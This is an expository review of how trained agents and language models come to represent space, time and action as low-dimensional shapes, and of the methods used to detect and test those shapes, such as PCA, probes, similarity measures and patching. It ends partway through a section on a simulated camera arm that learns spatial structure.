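# Low-dimensional geometry in the world models of trained agents and sequence models

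## What it means for a network to represent space, time and action geometrically

Neural networks that learn to predict sequences, or to act in an environment, often develop internal activity with a recognizable shape. In a network that controls a moving agent, the activity may form a flat map of the places the agent visits. In a language model, the activity for the seven days of the week lies on a ring. These shapes appear during training without anyone designing them, and researchers in machine learning and neuroscience want to know why. One long-standing explanation is that the shapes reflect the effects of actions. A step to the left changes the view in a regular way and a step to the right undoes the change, so a network that has to predict the next view could develop activity with the same structure. Language models also form rings and maps, even though they don't take steps through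 an environment.

### Activations as points in a space

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. That point is the layer's representation of the input. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and "geometry" here means the shape of that cloud.

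Many models contain an encoder, which compresses each observation into a vector. The space of those vectors is called the latent space. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. So when we describe how a transformer represents a word, we have to specify the layer and the position in the text.

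### World models and lookup tables

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses. Here it has a narrower meaning: an internal state of a network that tracks the state of its environment, or of the process generating its data, and supports prediction. The environment's state is its actual condition, such as where a robot is, while an observation is what the sensors record, such as a camera image, which usually shows only part of the scene. Some models predict the next observation from earlier observations alone, while action-conditioned models also use the action. Inverse dynamics models infer the action from the observations before and after it.

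Good predictions don't establish that a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. It never errs, and it contains no model of the game. Their definition therefore looks inside the network. Write W for the world, X for the network's input, Z for its activations at some layer and M for a simplified description of the world. A camera or other observation process α turns W into X, and the early layers f₁ turn X into Z. The activations contain a world model if simple functions φ and g exist such that

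φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

In their illustration, W is a real living room, M is a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan, and g reads that place off the activations. The function g must be simple, because a complicated enough one could extract almost anything. Usually it has to be linear, which makes it a linear probe.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. This excludes more than one might expect, because the input itself can contain a model of the world. Counts of which words appear near each other, for example, already contain a rough linear model of facts about geography and society. Similarly, if a network sees one number per time step from a physical system with n variables, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that,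 under mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings trace out a smoothly deformed copy of the whole system. The input would therefore already contain any such copy found in the network's activations.

The output can also make a finding trivial, because a network whose task is to report coordinates will hold coordinates. Li and colleagues therefore reserve the word "emergent" for world models that no simple function could recover from the output. Finally, the world model should be causal, meaning that later computation depends on it. Researchers test this by intervening on the activations as the network runs and observing the output. In a transformer, they may have to change activations at several layers at once, because several layers can write the same information into the residual stream. These criteria cover only states, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future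 work.

### Dimension, neighbours and distance

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder with a 64-dimensional latent space on images of a single dot on a white canvas. Two numbers are enough to specify the dot's position. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, two directions carried essentially all the variation, and a regular grid of dot positions came out as a nearly square grid. The intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point, was therefore 2, while the ambient dimension was 64.

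That dot world is flat. In general, the representations of a variable lie on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that may bend. If it bends, counting principal components overstates its intrinsic dimension. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 because a single angle locates any point on it, but it has two principal components because it spans a plane.

Shape also includes both topology, meaning which points are neighbours, and metric, meaning how far apart they are. Stretching a rubber map changes only the metric. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words to the cells of a square grid, took a random walk over the grid, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. With enough of the list in context, the model's representations of the words formed a grid with the right neighbours but uneven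 spacing. The grid was wide in the middle and cramped at the edges, apparently because the random walk passed through the middle more often.

A position also needs a frame of reference. An egocentric position is relative to the agent's own body ("an arm's length ahead"), and an allocentric position is relative to the surroundings ("beside the north wall"). An agent that senses only its own movements can get from the first to the second by adding those movements up, which is called path integration. In *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026) gave a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) the letters in a scene one by one, along with the displacement to the next letter. The network never received a position, but the researchers could decode each letter's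 absolute position from the network's activity.

### Eight rooms in a ring

As an example, an agent moves through a building with eight rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise, each with a different picture on the wall. The agent has two actions, "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", and each always moves it one room in the named direction. A network receives the current picture and the action and has to predict the next picture.

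It could memorize all sixteen combinations. Or it could place room k on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 45k degrees:

room k → (cos 45k°, sin 45k°).

If angles are measured clockwise, the action "clockwise" is now a rotation by 45 degrees in every room, and "anticlockwise" is a rotation by −45 degrees. Opposite actions cancel, and eight steps in the same direction add up to 360 degrees and lead back to the starting room. Three steps clockwise and one anticlockwise add up to 90 degrees, so the network could get that route right without ever having seen it.

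A line can't represent "clockwise" as the same shift in every room. With the rooms numbered 0 to 7, the move adds 1 everywhere except in room 7, where it subtracts 7. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves a version of this for a plane that wraps around both left to right and top to bottom. Two numbers fix the agent's position there, but representing every move as a linear map takes four, because each cyclic coordinate needs two dimensions to rotate in.

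The rotation is right only if encoding the picture after a move gives the same point as encoding the picture before the move and then rotating that point. Ivashkov and colleagues write this as f(a(o)) = g_a(f(o)), where f is the encoder, o the observation, a the action and g_a the action's counterpart in latent space. They proved that if the equation holds exactly for every action, any sequence of actions in the world corresponds to the sequence of their latent counterparts.

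Placing the rooms in order around a circle is only one of many arrangements that satisfy the equation. It holds trivially if all eight rooms share a single point, which researchers call representation collapse. It also holds if each room has its own axis in eight dimensions and each action permutes the axes. Prediction is then perfect, but every room is equally far from every other, so the distances show no ring. A third arrangement places room k at 135k degrees. The eight points are still distinct, each action is still a rotation and opposite actions still cancel, but neighbouring rooms are 135 degrees apart, so a walk around the building traces an eight-pointed star. The squared distance between neighbours is about 0.59 on the ring and 3.41 on the star. Reliable actions alone therefore don't select the ring, though anything in training that favours small steps would.

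If the action labels are scrambled, the agent still moves to one of the two adjacent rooms, but a coin toss picks the label, whichever way the agent goes. "Clockwise" no longer corresponds to a particular displacement, and the best the network can do is give each neighbour a probability of one half. The network could still recover the ring from adjacency alone, because from room 3, for example, the agent only ever reaches rooms 2 and 4. Scrambling the labels is therefore a weaker test than it seems. To remove the ring from the data altogether, an experimenter would have to let the agent jump to any room at random.

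### Three strengths of the consistency hypothesis

The consistency hypothesis is the claim that spatial geometry arises in a network because actions have reliable effects on observations. The idea goes back to Henri Poincaré's account of space. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) turned it into a condition on training data, that the environment must stay unchanged while the agent moves. People who invoke the idea may mean that reliable action effects are sufficient for the geometry, necessary for it, or only one of several regularities that can produce it.

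Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a recurrent agent that learned to solve mazes for reward and concluded that sustained sensorimotor interaction is enough for compact world models to emerge. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the results of Ratzon and Barak (2025) in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*. Their basic world is a row of S states in which each action reliably moves the agent by up to A places. Every state and action has its own input axis, so the input doesn't indicate which states are neighbours. When A was small, the network's last hidden layer stayed disordered. It represented the states in order only when A grew in proportion to S and the network was deep enough.

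Their explanation is that deep networks tend towards solutions that use few directions, and a long reach makes a few directions very useful. They worked this out for the best linear predictor in a cyclic version of the task. Its effective dimension grows with S if the reach is fixed, but only with S/A if the reach grows with the world. The two leading directions are then the sine and cosine of the state, which are the coordinates of the ring of rooms.

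*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) measures predictions to test whether networks learn a world's rule, which gives only indirect evidence about the shape of their internal representations. It illustrates the problem with a ring of four states, where left undoes right and four lefts make a full turn, then tests worlds of 1,024 states. Detkov and Thomson withheld 5% of the transitions, chosen so that the remaining ones and the rule would imply them. For example, if left leads from 2 to 1, right must lead from 1 to 2. Transformers that saw every intermediate state fitted the training data but were at chance on the withheld inverses. Hiding the intermediate state in two-step paths raised accuracy to at least 93%. Neither method worked for worlds whose rule was that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. The actions were perfectly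 reliable throughout, but the outcome depended on the training objective, so reliability is sufficient, if at all, only with the right objective and the right network.

A network seems to need information about actions to learn what each action does, but not to arrange its states in a shape. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues showed that unordered observations can't determine what actions do. If an agent can change colour, for example, the same snapshots could come from a world where the action runs from red to green to blue, or from one where it runs from red to blue to green. The network therefore has to see transitions to learn the effects of actions, but this doesn't show that its states need actions to form a shape. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, separate the two questions mathematically for a class of models with Gaussian latent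 states. Recovering the states depends on a property of their spectrum, while recovering the dynamics depends on having enough variation in the actions. When Park and colleagues gave Llama only pairs of neighbouring words from a ring, with no actions, the word representations still formed a ring in their top two principal components.

### Other regularities that could produce the shape

That leaves the weakest version, which has at least one rival explanation, smooth change over time. Consecutive video frames mostly show the same things in slightly different places, so an encoder that keeps consecutive frames close together may recover those places with no record of any action. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that this works under certain assumptions. The hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and each one's next value is ρ times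 its present value plus noise, with ρ between 0 and 1. The encoder must keep paired observations close while its outputs keep a standard Gaussian spread. It is then optimal only if it recovers the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. This is because the linear part of any learned coordinate has correlation ρ across a pair, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinearity in the map makes paired outputs agree less. They also proved that, within the broader class of worlds they consider, only the Gaussian distribution has this guarantee, which does not cover a ring of equally visited rooms.

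Co-occurrence statistics can similarly shape the layout of symbols, even when the symbols don't resemble each other. Park and colleagues tracked the sum of squared distances between the representations of linked words, the same quantity that distinguishes the ring of rooms from the star. The sum fell as the model read more of the sequence and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose sharply. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), a follow-up using the same task, reports that models have difficulty using such layouts.

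The need to predict could also produce this geometry, whatever the source of the data. To predict well, a network needs a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and a position is often the most compact one. If the agent in the ring could jump from any room to any other, a table of transitions would need 56 entries, whereas a map needs eight positions. Ventura and colleagues make this argument for their letter scenes, where the network named the right letter for 99.2% of displacements they had withheld over the first 100 steps, which a table of past transitions couldn't do. But their displacements were also entirely reliable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having to predict from the effect of consistent action.

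A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together, so it may preserve some spatial order even before training, which makes an untrained copy the obvious baseline. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) attributes the encoding of direction and position beyond what the convolutional design supplies to training in a physical world. The training objective can also shape the geometry. Ivashkov and colleagues found that actions in their dot world acted as nearly constant shifts in latent space, although the objective did not explicitly require this. They suspect the shifts arose because the model had to infer the action from two successive latent vectors, and storing the action in the difference between them is an easy way to keep it recoverable.

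## How geometric structure is detected and tested

Any claim that a network contains a ring or a map depends on a procedure for reducing, measuring or altering its activations, because nobody can plot points in 4,096 dimensions. The ring of eight rooms is a convenient check on these procedures because the right answer is known for each of its three arrangements: the ring itself, the eight-pointed star, and one separate axis per room.

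### Principal components and effective dimension

Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). They record the activations for many inputs, subtract the average, and compute the covariance matrix C, which gives how much each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, which are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them, from largest to smallest. Most published pictures of rings and arcs show the activations projected onto the top two or three components.

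The eigenvalues also give a measure of effective dimension, the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. For eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 34, so the ratio is 10²/34, or about 2.9. It is below 4 because two of the four directions carry most of the variance. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, writes the same quantity as (tr C)²/tr(C²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

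The ratio counts straight directions, so it is 2 for both the ring of rooms and the star, even though the ring's intrinsic dimension is 1. With a separate axis for each room it is 7, because subtracting the average removes one of the eight dimensions. A low ratio therefore rules out separate axes but can't distinguish the ring from the star. Local curvature differs between them. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measures it by taking the difference between each activation vector and the next, then the angle between successive differences. The angle is 0 on a straight path. On a clockwise walk through the rooms, it is 45 degrees for the ring, 135 for the star and 120 for separate axes.

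PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, which may not reflect the structure a researcher is looking for. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examines networks trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, here 59. Earlier work had described two algorithms in such networks, "clock" and "pizza", and associated a disc-shaped plot with pizza. The paper finds that the clock network produces the same disc, because the leading components mostly reflect how strongly the neurons are active.

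### Arcs and waves from smooth data

PCA also has a more general problem. It produces arcs and waves from almost any data that vary smoothly, including data with no structure beyond the smoothness. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed this for a random walk, where each point is the previous one plus a random step. For a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position at step t along the k-th component is proportional to

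cos(πkt/n),

and that component carries a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore has about 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

The first component of an unbiased random walk changes steadily from start to end, while the second falls and then rises again. Plotting the second against the first gives an arc, because the first follows cos θ and the second follows cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, which is a parabola in cos θ. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop, even though the walk never returned to an earlier point. These figures are called Lissajous curves.

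The waves come from a symmetry in the similarities. Suppose the items have a natural order and the similarity of any two depends only on how far apart they are. If the order wraps around, shifting every item by one place leaves the table of similarities unchanged, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. If the order has two ends instead, the ends alter the waves slightly. When similarity fades with distance, the waves with the longest wavelengths have the largest eigenvalues, so PCA puts them first. Park (2024) derived the corresponding result for grids in any number of dimensions in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including that of a sphere, where spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines.

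Statisticians have long called the arc a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found two horseshoes in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, one for each party. They measured the distance d between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed. They then replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which hardly changes small distances but compresses large ones. To these distances they applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The method squares the distances, subtracts row and column averages, and multiplies by −½ to get a table of inner products. The leading eigenvectors of that table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates.

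To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues analysed members spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With exact distances, scaling would return the line. The compressed distances are accurate only for members who are close together, so the line bends into a horseshoe. A member at x has a first coordinate proportional to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and a second that follows cos(6.39(x − ½)), apart from a constant. The order of members along the curve is still correct.

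In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) similarly reports that the method yields oscillating components from recordings that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that differ only in when they occur. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can share the same components, so the components don't reveal what produced the data. These concerns apply directly to trained agents, whose activity usually changes gradually as they move.

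The eigenvalues help distinguish a ring from an arc. On an evenly sampled ring, the sine and cosine of each frequency have equal eigenvalues, whereas in the random walk the first eigenvalue is four times the second. But even a genuine ring may reflect only that items become less similar the farther apart they are on a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to explain why a language model's months form a ring. On this account, the ring is really present in the activations, but is caused by a regularity in the text. A curved plot alone is therefore weak evidence for any more specific explanation, including one based on actions.

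One remedy is to compare the curve with simulated data that lack the structure in question. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a curve in the input image rotates through 360 degrees. The second and third waves accounted for 18.3% and 12.0% of the variance in the response, against 0.04% each for a plain circle with matched noise, so noise doesn't explain them. Smoothness still could, because any smooth closed curve that isn't perfectly round has such waves. For a moving agent, a better comparison is to shift the record of positions in time relative to the record of activity, which keeps both smooth but removes the correspondence between them.

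### Linear probes and their controls

To find out whether language models represent geography, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the activations for n place names in a matrix A, with one row per place and d columns, and the latitudes and longitudes in a matrix Y. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimize

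‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The solution, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so λ sets the balance between small errors and small weights. λ was chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out some of the training places, fits W to the others, and uses it to predict the ones left out.

The fit to the training places is worthless as evidence when d is larger than n. With 40 places and 4,096 dimensions, fitting latitude alone means solving AW = Y, a set of 40 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless the 40 activation vectors are linearly dependent, W = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Y solves them exactly for any Y, whether it holds the true latitudes, shuffled latitudes, or unrelated numbers. A small λ makes the fit only slightly worse. When Karkada and colleagues increased the number of dimensions given to a probe, its training error vanished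 once there were as many dimensions as training points, and its error on new points peaked at that point.

Researchers score probes on held-out data, usually by R², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions account for. They can repeat the procedure with permuted labels, for example by giving each place another place's coordinates. The score should fall to about zero or below. If it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets, such as two names for the same place. Probing an untrained copy of the network provides a separate baseline, and only the improvement over it is due to training.

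Testing a probe on randomly withheld recordings may not be enough to show that a representation contains a ring. Suppose the network gives each of the eight rooms its own axis. With many recordings from each room, a random split leaves every room in the training set. The probe can then assign each axis the coordinates of its room and predict the withheld recordings perfectly, although the representation contains no ring. If the researcher instead withholds every recording from room 5, the probe has no data for learning that room's coordinates. If the representation is a true ring, the other seven rooms determine the probe completely, and it places room 5 correctly.

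Gurnee and Tegmark note that if a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could put every city at its country's centre. To test for this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. The probe's errors grew but stayed well below chance level. They caution that the model could still have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow national borders. They also fitted probes to only the leading principal components, which leaves far fewer weights for memorizing the answers.

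A linear probe can also miss information that is present. In the star arrangement, every room has its own point, yet the best linear probe for the ring coordinates has an R² of exactly 0, because cos 45k° and sin 45k° are uncorrelated with cos 135k° and sin 135k° over the eight rooms. Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is available, since later layers may not use it.

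### Comparing distances and finding loops

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of distances without fitting a map between them. For each of the 28 pairs among the eight rooms, the researcher records the distance between the activations and the number of steps between the rooms, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists. The 28 distances aren't independent, because each room appears in seven of them, so a significance test has to shuffle the rooms rather than the pairs. Activation vectors in language models tend to share a large common component, which makes the angle between any two of them small, so researchers subtract the mean first.

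*Context Is King* (2026) applies this analysis to prompts that arrange familiar concepts in a ring. Across eight models, the strength of the ring had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on questions about which items were adjacent. The paper notes that this correlation is not independent of model size.

Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points directly. It centres both sets, scales them to the same size, and finds the rotation or reflection that minimises the total squared distance between corresponding points. The remaining squared distance is the misfit. This is a stricter test than a linear probe, which can also stretch or shear the points or discard most of their dimensions.

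Centred kernel alignment compares two tables of inner products. If X and Y hold the two centred sets of points, with one row per item, its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, and allows the two spaces to have different numbers of dimensions. A middling score can mean very little, however. Eight separate axes score 0.53 against the ring, and they would score the same if the rooms were shuffled.

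Persistent homology finds holes in a set of points, whatever the exact distances between them. It joins every pair of points closer than some radius r, fills in any triangle whose three sides are joined, and repeats this as r grows. Loops that last over a wide range of r count as structure, and short-lived ones count as noise. With the eight rooms on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at r = 0.77, when neighbours join, and disappears at r = 1.85, when triangles first cover the centre. Holes also distinguish a torus, which has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity, from a sphere, which has a cavity but no loop.

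The method doesn't distinguish the ring from the star, because the eight points are the same and only their labels differ. It also needs enough points to cover the shape. It can expose a PCA artefact only if researchers apply it to the full activations. If they applied it only to the second and third principal components of a random walk, it could find the loop that the projection created.

The measures disagree about the three arrangements as follows:

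| Measure | Ring | Star | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Angle between successive steps | 45° | 135° | 120° |
| Rank correlation with steps apart | 1 | −0.21 | undefined |
| CKA with the ring | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe on a withheld room | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Lasting loop | yes | yes | no |

### Dictionary features that tile a curve

All of these methods except PCA and persistent homology require the researcher to guess the variable in advance. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidate variables. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as D·ReLU(Ex), where the columns of D are a large dictionary of directions and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once.

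Two directions are enough to span the plane of a ring, but both would have to be active almost everywhere on it. The sparsity penalty instead favours a larger set of directions that together cover the ring, each active on a short stretch. Directions for neighbouring stretches are similar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this similarity to search for rings without choosing a concept in advance. They grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result with PCA. One of the groups they found corresponded to the days of the week.

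Two indices help distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two simpler ones that share a plane. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes under any rotation. If it is near zero, the feature splits into two independent variables, as latitude and longitude might. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A high value suggests separate features that are never active together, such as one for each breed of dog. The weekday ring had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups did, so it was less likely to be either kind of composite.

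The number of tiles depends on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty, so it doesn't measure how many values the network distinguishes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes another effect that is easy to misread. Probes for the number of characters so far in a line responded most strongly near their own count, then weakly again at counts some distance away. The weaker responses arise because the model represents many positions in a few dimensions, and a sum of a few waves can't form a single narrow peak without smaller peaks beside it. They therefore don't show that the model fails to distinguish the two counts.

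### Interventions

To find out whether the network uses a shape, researchers have to change it. In subspace patching, they run the network on two inputs and save the activations h and h* at the same layer and position. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane of the ring, they replace h with

h + UUᵀ(h* − h)

and let the rest of the network run. This transfers the position on the ring from the second input and leaves everything else as it was. If the network uses the ring, its output should change to match. Engels and colleagues report interventions of this general kind on weekday and month arithmetic in two language models.

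Any large enough disturbance will change the output, so a patch has to have a larger effect than one of equal size in a random plane, or one carrying the wrong value. Yang adds that patching can create activations the network would never produce on its own. A successful patch therefore shows that later layers can use the direction, but not that they normally do. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the network may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

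To test whether the curve between points matters, researchers compare a straight route with one that follows the curve. Patching one point at a time doesn't test this. Between opposite rooms on the ring, the straight route (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ passes through the centre at t = ½, which is equally far from all eight rooms and corresponds to no observation. A route around the ring passes through the rooms in between. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) built such routes for language models. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them over all cases with the same answer (Wednesday, for example), and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. The curved route from position u₀ to position u₁ is s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁).

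On the curved route, the model's answers moved through adjacent days in order, while on the straight route they jumped between days that weren't adjacent. Part of this result is built into the method, because a curve from Tuesday to Thursday that passes through the average activation for Wednesday should produce "Wednesday" on the way. Wurgaft and colleagues got stronger evidence from the reverse experiment. They searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the path they found followed the bend of the curve.

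### The action test

None of these methods tests whether actions have consistent counterparts inside the network. The direct test is to learn an action map g_a from data and check whether the equation from the ring of rooms, f(a(o)) = g_a(f(o)), holds for new observations. Yang's version starts with pairs of activations, h before the action and h′ after it. For each action a, a regression fits an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift:

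A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a.

The researcher then applies the map to held-out starting points and computes the relative error ‖A_a(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖. Predicting no change scores 1. A second baseline predicts the action's average displacement, which can be as good as the full affine map when the layout is flat. On the ring of rooms, the displacements for "clockwise" point in all directions and average to zero, so this baseline also scores 1, while a rotation predicts every move perfectly. If a coin toss picks the action labels, the best map predicts the midpoint between the two neighbouring rooms, and its error is 0.92.

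Maps that are accurate over one step can still fail over several, because small errors can accumulate. Yang therefore also compares A_b(A_a(h)) with the network's own activation after both actions, and checks that the map for an inverse action leads back to the start. Comparing decoded labels would not be enough. If a prompt describes filling a container with red and then with blue, a probe may correctly read "blue" from a predicted point that is far from the true one, and a map that ignored the first action would get the same label. In the language model Qwen3-4B, the affine maps at the layer Yang chose for the main test had an average error of 0.519 on new containers, and none passed the two-step test.

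A pass wouldn't reveal the shape of the representation, because all three arrangements of the rooms satisfy the equation. The test can also be too lenient. Yang built artificial activations for which the correct maps were known, and the test recovered those maps almost perfectly. He then distorted the activations so that no single affine map was right for all of them. The error rose, but the maps still passed in 7 of the 30 most distorted cases.

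## A simulated arm that learns space by predicting what it will see

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz tested the consistency hypothesis directly by training the same network on data in which actions have reliable effects and on data in which they don't, then comparing the resulting shapes. They used a simulated arm that carries a camera. The network receives postures and images but no coordinates, and has to predict the image that a new posture will give. The training conditions come from Poincaré's account of how the idea of space could arise from sensations alone.

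### Changes that movement can cancel

If a bottle moves one metre away, walking one metre towards it restores the original view, but no movement does so if the bottle turns from green to red. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) explains Poincaré's 1895 argument that a change is spatial if it is compensable, meaning that the observer can cancel it by moving. The same movement cancels the same displacement whether the object is a bottle or a chair, which would explain why space seems independent of the things in it.

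On this account, what counts as spatial depends on what the agent can do. An arm confined to a plane can't cancel an object's movement out of that plane, so it would have to treat the movement as a change in the object itself. But an agent that could adjust its sensors' sensitivity could cancel a change in lighting. Laflaquière and colleagues point out that brightness would then become an extra "spatial" dimension for it.

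In 2003, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal expressed the idea mathematically by treating the sensor's reading as a function of the motor state, with the environment's state as an unknown parameter. Terekhov and O'Regan described how an agent could extract displacements from such data in *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013), and returned to the topic in a 2016 article. Their simplest agent is a tray with one light sensor that a muscle slides from side to side. It receives the brightness and a signal from the muscle, but not the sensor's position. The agent scans the scene, recording the brightness at each muscle signal, and scans again after the scene shifts. It then pairs the muscle signals that gave the same brightness before and after the shift, which gives a function from old signals to new ones.

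A given shift produces the same function whatever the scene contains and wherever the shift starts, so the function is the displacement itself, expressed in muscle signals. Terekhov and O'Regan confirmed this in simulation with a square retina that slid in two dimensions, compiling 8,281 such functions. By applying several functions in succession, the agent could also identify different routes to the same place. The retina could slide but not rotate, so the agent classified position as spatial and orientation as non-spatial.

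They also describe an agent that lives in a world made only of sounds and develops the same kind of displacements in pitch. They conclude that the agent needs only the right regularities between its actions and its sensations, even if no physical space underlies them. This conclusion is close to the strongest version of the consistency hypothesis, but they add that the environment must be varied enough for each displacement to have an unambiguous effect.

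### Equal displacements from unequal movements

For the arm, let p be the camera's position relative to the arm's base, e the state of the room, and S(p, e) the resulting image. Moving the room by a displacement δ has the same effect on the image as moving the camera by the opposite displacement:

S(p, e + δ) = S(p − δ, e).

The motor state is the set of joint angles, and it determines p. But turning a joint by ten degrees moves the camera by different amounts in different postures, and several postures can put the camera in the same place. The joint angles therefore have a different geometry from the camera's positions.

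Images can correct for this if different positions give different images. While the room stays still, two postures that give the same image must put the camera in the same place. Because nearby positions also give similar images, the data contain the topology of the camera's positions.

Distances require the room to move as well. Suppose posture a gives an image of the top of a bottle and posture b gives an image of the bottom. The room then moves by δ, and two other postures, a′ and b′, now give those same two images. By the equation above, the camera's position in a′ is p_a + δ and its position in b′ is p_b + δ, so

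p_b′ − p_a′ = p_b − p_a.

The joints turned by different amounts, but the camera moved the same distance in the same direction. Enough of these comparisons establish which camera movements are equal throughout the arm's reach.

Laflaquière and colleagues applied both steps to a simulated arm with four joints and six light receptors. After the first step, the set of camera positions formed a curved tube that preserved which positions were neighbours but not the distances between them. The second step replaced distances that should be equal with their average and flattened the tube into a regular sheet. However, the program calculated the compensating postures from the arm's known mechanics and the object's true displacement, so the simulation showed what structure the data contain but not whether a learning system would extract it.

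### A predictor with no spatial objective

The network of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz has two parts. An encoder turns a motor state m into a representation h of three numbers, a size they chose so that they could plot it. A predictor then receives the representation of the current posture, the representation of the next posture and the current image, and outputs the next image:

(h_t, h_t+1, s_t) → predicted s_t+1.

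The same encoder processes both postures. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual images, averaged over transitions, and this objective has no term for positions, distances or the shape of h. The predictor receives information about posture only through the three numbers, so any prediction that depends on posture has to use them.

They expected a spatial layout because it would help with cases that were new to the network. If two postures have always given the same image, encoding them identically lets the network predict that they will also give the same image in a new situation.

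The first of their two worlds is a 10 by 10 grid that wraps around at the edges. Each square has a reading of four numbers, which varies smoothly from square to square. The sensor can reach a 5 by 5 area around the agent's base, and three motor commands between 0 and 1 control it:

p = 4(∛m₁, ∛m₂) − 2.

The cube roots distort the distances, and the third motor command has no effect. To represent position correctly, the encoder has to discard that command and undo the distortion in the other two.

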